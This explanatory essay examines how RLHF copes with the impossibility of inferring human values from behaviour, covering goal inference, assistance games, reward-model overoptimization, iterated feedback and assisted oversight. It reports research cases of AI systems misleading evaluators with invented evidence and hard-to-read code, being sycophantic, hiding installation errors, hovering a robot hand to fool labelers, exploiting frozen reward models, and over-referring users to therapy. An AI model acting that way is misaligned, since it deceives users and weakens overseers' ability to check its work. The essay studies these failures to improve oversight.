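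After gains of this size, a more detailed model of human error would have had to improve results further by enough to justify the extra work. But labelers' judgments shaped both the training reward and the win rates, so a bias they shared would have raised both. If they liked confident answers, for example, InstructGPT would have learned to sound confident and won more comparisons.

InstructGPT also improved on measures that depended less on its labelers' tastes, so it had learned more than how to please them. When an answer was supposed to use only information from the prompt, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but it did not improve significantly on two tests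 of social bias.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which does not predict how often people's judgments and values conflict. They suggest that in ordinary summarization and instruction-following, the two conflict rarely or mildly enough for labelers' judgments to be a useful target. This discovery could not have come from the theory, and it may not hold for tasks where labelers find mistakes harder to see.

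### What goal inference could do

Several researchers had built methods that include the kind of assumptions about human error that the theorem calls for. Owain Evans and Noah Goodman (2015) and Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) modeled short-sighted people who ignore any reward beyond a certain number of steps. Shah and colleagues also asked whether a machine could learn people's biases from data, so that researchers would not have to specify them.

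Suppose someone buys a snack one step away and so misses a much better meal six steps away. An observer who assumes she plans well will conclude that she prefers the snack. An observer who knows she looks only three steps ahead will conclude nothing about the meal, because she never considered it. If the observer doesn't know how far ahead she looks, moving the meal closer would help distinguish short-sightedness from dislike, but only if the observer already assumes that short-sightedness is the kind of mistake she makes.

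*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead assumed that people plan a few steps, act, and then plan again. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent wants a blue gem that it can reach only by collecting two more keys. It uses its first key on a nearby door and gets stuck. The program can still infer that the agent wanted the blue gem, because its model of planning allows for plans that fail.

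The program keeps many guesses about the agent, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit the move. It extends a plan only when that plan runs out, and it stops each search for a plan after a random amount of computation to imitate an agent's limited patience.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this program with a standard method that assumes noisy rationality. The table shows how often each approach ranked the correct goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's behaviour, and its average computing time per step.

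| Task | Possible goals | Accuracy, limited planning | Accuracy, noisy rationality | Seconds, limited planning | Seconds, noisy rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The standard method did no better than chance on two tasks, mostly because its calculations had not converged. When it was given the agent's whole route in advance, it was correct 80% to 100% of the time on the four tasks. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence of faster computation than of a better theory of human error. Stronger evidence for the theory comes from a pilot study in which eight people guessed agents' goals. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new program's, but at only 0.51 with the standard method's, even when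 that method was given the route in advance.

The program also identified the goals of five human players correctly in 79% of cases on one task and 73% on another. But it needed a list of every possible goal and a symbolic description of what each action does. With 20 goals, it took 28 seconds per step. Nobody could list every possible goal of a person who asks for help with an essay, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the space of human goals "is easily infinite". Training a reward model requires only pairs of answers and someone to choose between them.

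### Objections to assistance games

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game, is a more general proposal. As Leike and colleagues describe it, the person and the machine start with the same prior, which gives a probability to each reward function the person might have. The person then observes which one is theirs, and both act to maximize it, so the machine has to learn about it from what the person does.

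Their first objection is that the machine's performance depends on the prior. Designers have to specify a prior over reward functions instead of a single reward function. If the prior gives zero probability to someone wanting tea, the machine will never conclude that they do, however many cups of coffee they pour away. This objection is fair, but a prior is easier to get right than a reward function, because it can be vague as long as it includes the correct answer. A neural reward model also favours some reward functions before it sees any data, but engineers don't have to write those tendencies down.

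Leike and colleagues also object that computing the best solution is "not realistic", because it prescribes behaviour for the person as well as the machine. In an efficient solution, the person might begin by sending the machine their reward function in code, but anyone who could do that could give the function to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm instead. People usually don't know all their own preferences, so assuming that they can observe their reward function removes much of the difficulty.

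Designers can avoid prescribing the person's behaviour by assuming that people act in some fixed way and finding the machine's best response. They then need an accurate model of how people act on their goals. This model is the planner, which the theorem shows cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Computation is another obstacle. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks because planning under uncertainty about the reward seemed intractable. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds in which the hidden goal had around ten or fewer possible values.

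The negative results gave engineers few alternatives they could have run. Amin and Singh's procedure requires a rational person and a great deal of control over that person's environment. An engineer who took Armstrong and Mindermann's advice in 2018 and looked for normative assumptions that people share would still have had to find them, build them into a loss function and show that it worked better than the existing one.

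### Does the theory matter only when labels are scarce?

Christiano has claimed that much earlier alignment research is necessary only if RLHF needs a prohibitive amount of human data. He was right that the amount was not prohibitive. The Atari agents needed 5,500 comparisons per game in 2017, and the summarizers needed about 65,000 in 2020. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts would yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. About 40 contractors could supply these.

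RLHF may come to need far fewer comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports a potential thousandfold gain in data efficiency over RLHF that uses a fixed set of comparisons, achieved by collecting comparisons as the model learns and choosing the most informative pairs of answers. If the same gain applied to the 2020 summaries, 65 comparisons would replace 65,000. That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the diminishing returns of 2017 reflected the cost of labels for Atari games more than any limit on how much people can teach with each comparison.

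*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, offers an explanation for RLHF's efficiency. A reward model learns about labelers' preferences only from their comparisons, so engineers could train the language model on those comparisons directly, and the reward model would seem to add nothing. The paper proves that both methods lead to the same result under idealized conditions.

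In practice, the two routes gave different results. The researchers used the 2020 summarization data, with the same comparisons, starting models and loss function for both routes. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the directly trained model's summaries to human ones 49.7% of the time, against 56.1% for the model trained further on new summaries ranked by a reward model. With a larger model, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%. The explanation that held up best in their tests is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A model can learn to judge from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among ways of writing that a simple judge would rate highly.

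This explains the efficiency without any claim about what labelers value. Cheap labels also made some parts of the theory less urgent. Amin and Singh worked out how few experiments could identify a reward function, and assistance games are partly about communicating goals efficiently. Both matter most when human data are scarce.

The impossibility theorem and Christiano's own "easy goal inference problem" both assume unlimited data, so cheap labels don't affect either. He probably didn't mean his remark about data to cover them, and if he did, he was wrong about them.

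### Assistance games at a larger scale

Later work has weakened the computational objection to assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game based on the video game *Minecraft*, in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The best assistant trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, built only about 7% of the house. Most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do very little.

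Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which blocks belong where and what the person will do next, and a search procedure to compare possible actions using those predictions. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of human behaviour, one of which approximated noisy rationality. After three minutes, that model had built 79% of a house, while real people had built 25%. It was by far the worst at predicting people's individual actions. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Noisy rationality, which works well enough as an assumption about how people compare two answers, therefore described people poorly when they carried out a long task.

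To train the imitating models, the researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people. They knew each person's goal because they had supplied the building plan, so they could learn how people act on a goal without also having to infer it. This is a sound way around the theorem for building houses, but it helps less with a person's values, because no experimenter can assign those.

In a test, human players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained by imitation, as in the first stage of RLHF, scored 1.7, and an expert human scored 4.0. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, partly because it is hard to say whether one action, such as moving left, is better than another, such as moving up. Their study shows that large assistance games are feasible, but not that they train better assistants than RLHF does.

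Others have since extended assistance games to language. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) represents a user's preferences as a set of goals written in ordinary language, each with a probability that changes during the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar representation to decide when an assistant should ask a question. Its method, REVOIR, estimates how much better the assistant could act with the answer, then subtracts the burden on the user of reading and replying.

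Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and acting on the right one is worth 1 and on the wrong one 0. If asking a question first lowers the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. Acting at once is worth only 0.5 on average if the user can't correct the result. But if the user can correct it, and a correction also lowers the value by 0.1, acting at once is worth 1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, for an average of 0.95. The assistant should then act first and let the user correct it.

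On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had wanted to choose their comparisons by the expected value of the information, but they left this to future work.

These results have limits. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add REVOIR to language models that others have already trained, so it does not replace RLHF. Language models also played the users in their experiments. An assistance game still depends on a good model of people, and a more capable language model does not automatically provide one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that using a larger language model to play the user did not produce significantly better assistants, but using a larger simulator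 trained for that purpose did.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can do without a model of human judgment. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, or run code on tests, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reinforcement learning then proceeds much as in RLHF, but labelers' preference for long answers can't affect the reward.

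Checkable rewards make value-inference theory less relevant to these tasks, but only because the tasks can be scored without inferring what people value. As with their earlier choices, developers adopted a signal they could easily collect and test.

Someone still has to decide what the program checks, and the check may not capture what users want. If a sorting program is tested on only three lists, code that stores the three answers will pass. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a programmer's goal as a set of tests and hiding some of them from the user, so that an assistant has a reason to fix bugs the user would miss. This could work well when people can express the code's purpose as tests. Someone asking whether to change careers can't supply such tests, so for requests like that developers still depend on judgments from people or from AI systems standing in for them.

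## Can repeated correction replace a model of human error?

The impossibility theorem concerns what an observer could infer from a complete record of someone's behaviour. Engineers who train reward models, however, can always collect more judgments, including judgments of whatever their system has just started doing. Suppose a reward model scores apologies too highly, and the language model learns to open every answer with one. Labelers who compare the new answers will prefer those that skip the apology. The next reward model will then score apologies lower, and the language model will apologise less often, without anyone having to work out why the first reward model went wrong.

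This would explain why practitioners could accept the theorem and continue their work, since people who can fix mistakes as they appear have less need for a theory that predicts them. The explanation also fits the timing, because the 2017 system already collected feedback throughout training.

### Frozen reward models

To test how much continuing feedback mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained one version of their system using only comparisons collected at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximized it could behave bizarrely. In the Atari game *Pong*, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

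The full system collected comparisons less often as training went on, at about half the rate after twice as many steps. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some labels for situations that only a trained agent reaches.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test on nine games. Their full schedule used 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch. No agent did significantly better this way, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents did much worse because they found behaviours that raised the frozen model's predicted reward while the game's actual score collapsed.

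Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of this kind only when they froze the feedback. If labeling continues, labelers see more clips of an exploit as the agent uses it more often, and they can mark it down. Performance still dipped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained random errors.

These experiments show that fresh labels can correct a reward model's mistakes about what the labeler prefers, but they provide much less evidence about the labeler's own mistakes. In the 2017 test without continuing feedback, and in most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the labeler was a program that read the true reward directly, so no exploit could fool it.

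### Rounds of feedback for language models

Anthropic tried the same idea on a general assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward models became less reliable at high scores, which the researchers attributed to a lack of training data there. So they trained the best assistant they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and trained new reward models and assistants on the old and new comparisons together. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons varied.

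To check that the benefit did not come simply from more data, they trained two assistants on datasets of equal size. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original collection, answers that a reward model had picked from several candidates, and answers from the newly trained assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

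The improvement also made further correction harder. The final reward model predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between the original answers but only 67% of their choices between answers from the newer assistants. As the answers improved, the differences between them became subtler. The crowdworkers' ratings of the assistants also didn't match the reward models' predictions.

An earlier version of the assistant told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this partly to their instructions for hostile conversations, which asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer. These comparisons taught the model what to avoid but gave it no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and they planned to ask for the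 best answer in future. To address this visible mistake, they needed to understand their own procedure, but they did not need a general theory of how people's choices relate to their values.

Other developers also work in rounds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a weekly cycle in which crowdworkers talk to the newest models and supply new comparisons. It also reports that Meta began training LLaMA-2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept these in the data mixture as new ones arrived. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) says working in rounds helps because it explores more of the possible answers, so the reward model less often has to score answers unlike its training data. According to Lambert, an important assumption of the field is that the best comparisons come from the current family of models.

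### The shape of overoptimization

Training against a reward model for too long can lower the quality that its score is supposed to measure. Researchers call this overoptimization, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have been too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labelers. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized language models against them, and recorded how the gold score changed.

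They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In both cases they measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

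The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how fast the damage accumulates. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, at d = 2, which means picking from about 150 answers. Picking from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, because more of the answers that the reward model ranks highest have scores that are too high. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

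Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

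"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual drop in answer quality under continued optimization mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn that this holds at any length, and optimization will eventually produce answers so long that it doesn't. New comparisons of those long answers would correct the error.

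Gao and colleagues also estimate how much fresh feedback could help. Suppose developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same throughout. The final gold score is then higher by

β × d × log k

For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model gives its best gold score, 1.36, when d is about 2.7. If training continues to d = 4, the score falls to 1.23. Four rounds of distance 1 would add up to a score of 4. The formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when each round covers too short a distance. But it shows why developers might prefer to collect more labels rather than work out a better theory of the ones they already have.

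Later work found similar curves in other settings. Direct preference optimization and related methods have no separate reward model to overoptimize, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also describes their curves, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

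Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with spread σ, and training can raise average quality by at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the model drift further doesn't help and risks overoptimization, so K should grow roughly with the logarithm of M. The limit rises slowly because training resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further improvement takes many more draws. If p is 1 and the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, going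 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted curve very closely matched the best quality achieved. For the smallest reward model, a curve that grew with the logarithm itself fitted about as well. The predicted curve also held when added random error changed about a third of the labels.

The limit applies to pairs of answers chosen without knowing how good they are. Developers who collect feedback in rounds break this assumption, because they choose new pairs from a model that earlier labels have improved. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their result, like value-inference theory, therefore concerns a fixed dataset, and it gives developers a reason not to rely on one.

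### The errors that correction leaves in place

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's actual quality, human evaluators' judgment of its quality, and the reward model's estimate. Because the labels are the evaluators' own judgments, new labels bring the reward model's estimates closer to what the evaluators think but cannot correct the evaluators' mistakes.

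Repeated correction therefore works only on bad habits that evaluators notice and dislike, because they score those lower in the next round. Their labels give training no reason to remove a habit they miss. If a habit makes answers look better than they are, evaluators score it higher, the model adopts it more often, and the next round rewards it again. The labelers who mistook length for quality, for example, would keep favouring longer answers in every round.

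Gao and colleagues, writing at OpenAI in 2022, acknowledge this limit. Their gold model is right by definition, so their curves measure only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. They describe the mismatch between labels and what people intend as another source of overoptimization, and call its absence from their experiment the main limitation of their work. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem for the more philosophical side of that problem.

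In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand by having people compare video clips and choose those in which it seemed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on a flat screen. More comparisons of the same clips would have rewarded hovering again. OpenAI solved the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. This was also a correction, but it changed what the evaluators could see, and it depended on someone realizing that they had been fooled.

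Mistaken feedback can also come from people who see everything and are trying to help. When contractors labeled clips for Ibarz and colleagues, they preferred those in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Their preferences created "reward pits", as the researchers call them, which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. In *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*, the contractors' feedback led to clearly worse play than feedback generated by a program, even though both kinds continued throughout training.

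Correction also comes too late for some mistakes. Leike and colleagues point out that a personal assistant should never send certain emails and that a cooking robot should never use poisonous ingredients. Engineers can let these mistakes happen in a simulation, label them and restart, but in the real world the system has to learn to avoid them without ever making them.

### Sycophancy

People often like to hear that they are right, so an answer that agrees with a user's mistake may win a comparison against one that corrects it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They looked for the cause in the comparisons developers use for training, and found that labelers were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written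 sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Sycophancy is hard to correct with more labels of the same kind, because a user who holds a false belief will have trouble noticing when an answer wrongly agrees with it. If labelers prefer answers that agree with false claims over answers that correct those claims, collecting more of these comparisons makes the problem worse.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good before the release.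 Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

OpenAI identified the fault and reversed it within days, which can be read as a success for repeated correction. But more feedback had helped cause the fault, and the trial users had liked the result. The correction came from people who looked at the model's behaviour as a whole and objected to it. It worked because the flattery was blatant. A milder version might have kept getting good ratings without causing public complaint.

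### When training misleads its evaluators

Wen and colleagues used tasks with known answers, so they could check whether evaluators' approval reflected real improvement. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

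The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people who had unlimited time to judge arguments about the same kind of question. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated their evaluators, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

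RLHF barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it changed how people judged them:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
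| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the first row, evaluators caught 59 of every 100 wrong answers before the model was trained and 35 afterwards, fewer than they would have caught by tossing a coin. The reading model had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being incorrect.

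Wen and colleagues trained against fixed rewards, so they did not test the effect of another round of feedback. Their figures suggest that if developers had trained the next reward model on these evaluators' judgments, most of the wrong answers to the reading questions would have counted as good. The evaluators became least reliable on the answers that the next round would have needed them to correct.

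The study's language models had only about 7 billion parameters, and its evaluators would surely have caught more errors if they'd had an afternoon for each answer. But professional labelers also work under time pressure. Their tasks rarely come with an answer key, so a developer would see approval rise without knowing that correctness had stayed the same.

The researchers also tried to find the misleading programs by examining the model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at detecting flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did no better than chance on flaws that had arisen unintentionally during RLHF.

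### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the robot hand's problem mathematically. It assumes that evaluators choose with noisy rationality, but based on what they believe happened rather than what did happen. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user.

To see how this goes wrong, suppose the installation works half the time, and a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the assistant leaves error messages visible, the evaluator sees a clean log after a success and an error after a failure. If it hides them, the evaluator always sees a clean log. Suppose also that a clean log makes the evaluator 90% confident that the installation worked.

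| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value according to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training on this evaluator's judgments teaches the assistant to hide errors without making it any better at installing software. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Repeating the comparison a thousand times would give the same result.

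Even if experience made the evaluator less trusting, she would still reward hiding errors more than honesty. Suppose she learns that a clean log reflects a real success only half the time, which is exactly true of an assistant that hides errors, and so she values each clean log at 0.5. Hiding errors then earns 0.5 on average. Leaving them visible earns only 0.25, because the honest assistant gets no credit for its failures and half credit for its successes. To reward honesty, she has to be able to tell which logs the assistant has tampered with.

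The reverse problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification, arises when an assistant sacrifices quality to make good work visible. For example, suppose a silent installation method always works and is worth 1. The evaluator sees no output and thinks there is a 60% chance that it worked, so she values it at 0.6. Another method also always works but is worth only 0.8 because it fills the screen with unwanted detail. The evaluator can see that this method worked and values it at 0.8, so training will favour it even though it is worse.

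Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They then suppose that the engineer knows exactly what evaluators believe after each observation. In the first example, the engineer would know that the evaluator gives a clean log 0.9 because they believe it means a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure. If a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, which the evaluator scores at 0, a success must be worth 0.9 / 0.9, or 1. The engineer could then work out that hiding errors gains nothing.

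This method sometimes recovers the true reward function, apart from a harmless constant, but in other realistic cases several reward functions still fit. Even when it succeeds, it needs a correct model of how evaluators form their beliefs. Repeated correction was supposed to make such a model of human error unnecessary.

### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Supporters of RLHF can answer that if evaluators miss things, developers should help them notice more. This reply depends on Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging a result is often easier than producing it.

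Leike and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take enormous computation, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip by following it. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems are hard to solve but easy to check in this way. Leike and colleagues accept that some tasks are exceptions, since judging whether "yes" is the right answer to a question can be as hard as answering it. They think the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one.

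The reading task used by Wen and colleagues is almost exactly this case, since the model had to choose between two answers and explain its choice. After training, its explanations made evaluators worse at spotting wrong answers. Checking a good argument may still have been easier for the evaluators than writing one, but a correction process needs them to succeed at checking in the time they have.

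The analogy also omits that the check on a round trip works for every proposed trip, including one designed to fool the checker. A hurried reader's check works on typical arguments, but training selects the arguments that pass it, and some of those pass because they contain errors the reader tends to miss.

### Assisted evaluation

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling to extend what people can evaluate. Developers first use ordinary reward modeling to train an AI system on a simple task that people can judge. That system then helps people evaluate a second system on a harder task, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on. For example, if the task is to write a novel, reading the whole book for each label would take too long. One assistant could summarize the plot, another could check the grammar, and others could follow the characters or assess the prose. Each job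 is simpler than writing a novel, so people could train the assistants first.

The scheme depends on dividing the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether a research paper's experiments took place, a system trained to write papers might invent them. Leike and colleagues suggest training one system to propose a division and another to point out what the division omits. They leave open whether small mistakes by the early assistants would grow at each step or developers could design the process to dampen them. Gao and colleagues describe RLHF as a first step toward recursive reward modeling, which they see as a way to reduce the errors that their own experiment left out.

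Debate gives each of two AI systems a reason to expose the other's mistakes to a human judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters could read and quote the passage, but the judges could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. In Wen and colleagues' study, a persuasive argument for one side misled people even though they had the text. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that it matters whether the AI has an opponent.

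OpenAI has trained models to criticize code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The model also found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. These results support assisted evaluation for code, where people can often confirm a bug once someone has pointed it out.

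Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a contest between a weaker system and a stronger one, and give both Elo ratings. They used four games: a debate, a game of social deception, finding deliberately planted flaws in code, and a simulated war. They also considered a chain of increasingly capable overseers, each supervising the next, as in recursive reward modeling. The final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger player in chess would be expected to take about 91% of the points. They estimated that the chain would succeed 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games.

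These estimates are extrapolated from games, and in some of the games the stronger system tries to deceive its overseer. A helpful assistant trained on slightly biased labels may be much easier to supervise. But the estimates are directly relevant to the question Leike and colleagues left open in 2018, and they suggest that a chain of assistants does not automatically correct its own mistakes.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey methods that rely less and less on people to judge each answer. As models reason for longer and act over more steps, human evaluation becomes more expensive, so developers turn to AI judges and to signals such as agreement among a model's own answers. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. A model and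 its evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stays flat or falls. Developers can detect this on tasks with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did. For advice about a friendship, developers would need independent evidence of how things turned out for the person who took it, perhaps years later.

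## Does language supply what behaviour alone cannot?

Separating a person's values from their mistakes requires normative assumptions, and people often put such assumptions into words. Someone who has eaten a third slice of cake says she wishes she hadn't, a reviewer explains why a film fails, and an advice columnist tells a reader that he is confusing loneliness with love. A record of meals, cinema tickets and phone calls would contain none of these judgements. A language model pretrained on a large share of what people have written learns to predict how they describe what they want and when they call something a mistake.

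This suggests another reason why engineers could proceed without addressing the impossibility theorem. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so labelers do not have to teach it what politeness or honesty is. Their choices only have to indicate which concepts it already has should raise the score.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent that had become good at a broad range of real tasks might have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation along the way. They wrote that the effort of communicating a reward function in terms of those concepts "could be much smaller than learning them from scratch". They also warned that a system that doesn't generalize as people do may solve tasks in surprising ways, however many labels it has.

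### Selecting a concept

Suppose a reward model starts with 1,000 equally plausible definitions of a good answer, and each comparison rules out half of those that remain. Ten comparisons would be enough to single one out, because ten halvings divide the number of definitions by 1,024. A model that started with no such definitions would need labels for nearly every kind of answer.

Pretraining also affects the argument about simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conceded that the sensible account of a person could be the shortest one in a specially designed programming language. A pretrained model is a little like such a language, since "what a careful doctor would recommend" takes a few words and an arbitrary list of rewards takes pages. Nobody had to know the right answer to design it, because it came from what people wrote. But the opposite of a value is about as short to describe as the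 value itself, as with "harmful" and "harmless", so the reversed account of a person is still just as simple, and someone has to tell the model which of the two to pursue.

A reward model can infer a concept from labelers' choices, but it will favour whichever concept fits those choices best. Suppose the labels on 100 comparisons match "sounds accurate" 95 times and "is accurate" 85 times, and the model assumes that 10% of labels are mistakes. Each extra match multiplies the odds in favour of a concept by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so a lead of ten matches favours "sounds accurate" by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. Even a model with a strong initial bias toward real accuracy would end up rewarding the appearance of accuracy. A written instruction to prefer accurate answers could avoid this error because it names the intended concept, so the model doesn't have to infer it from fallible choices.

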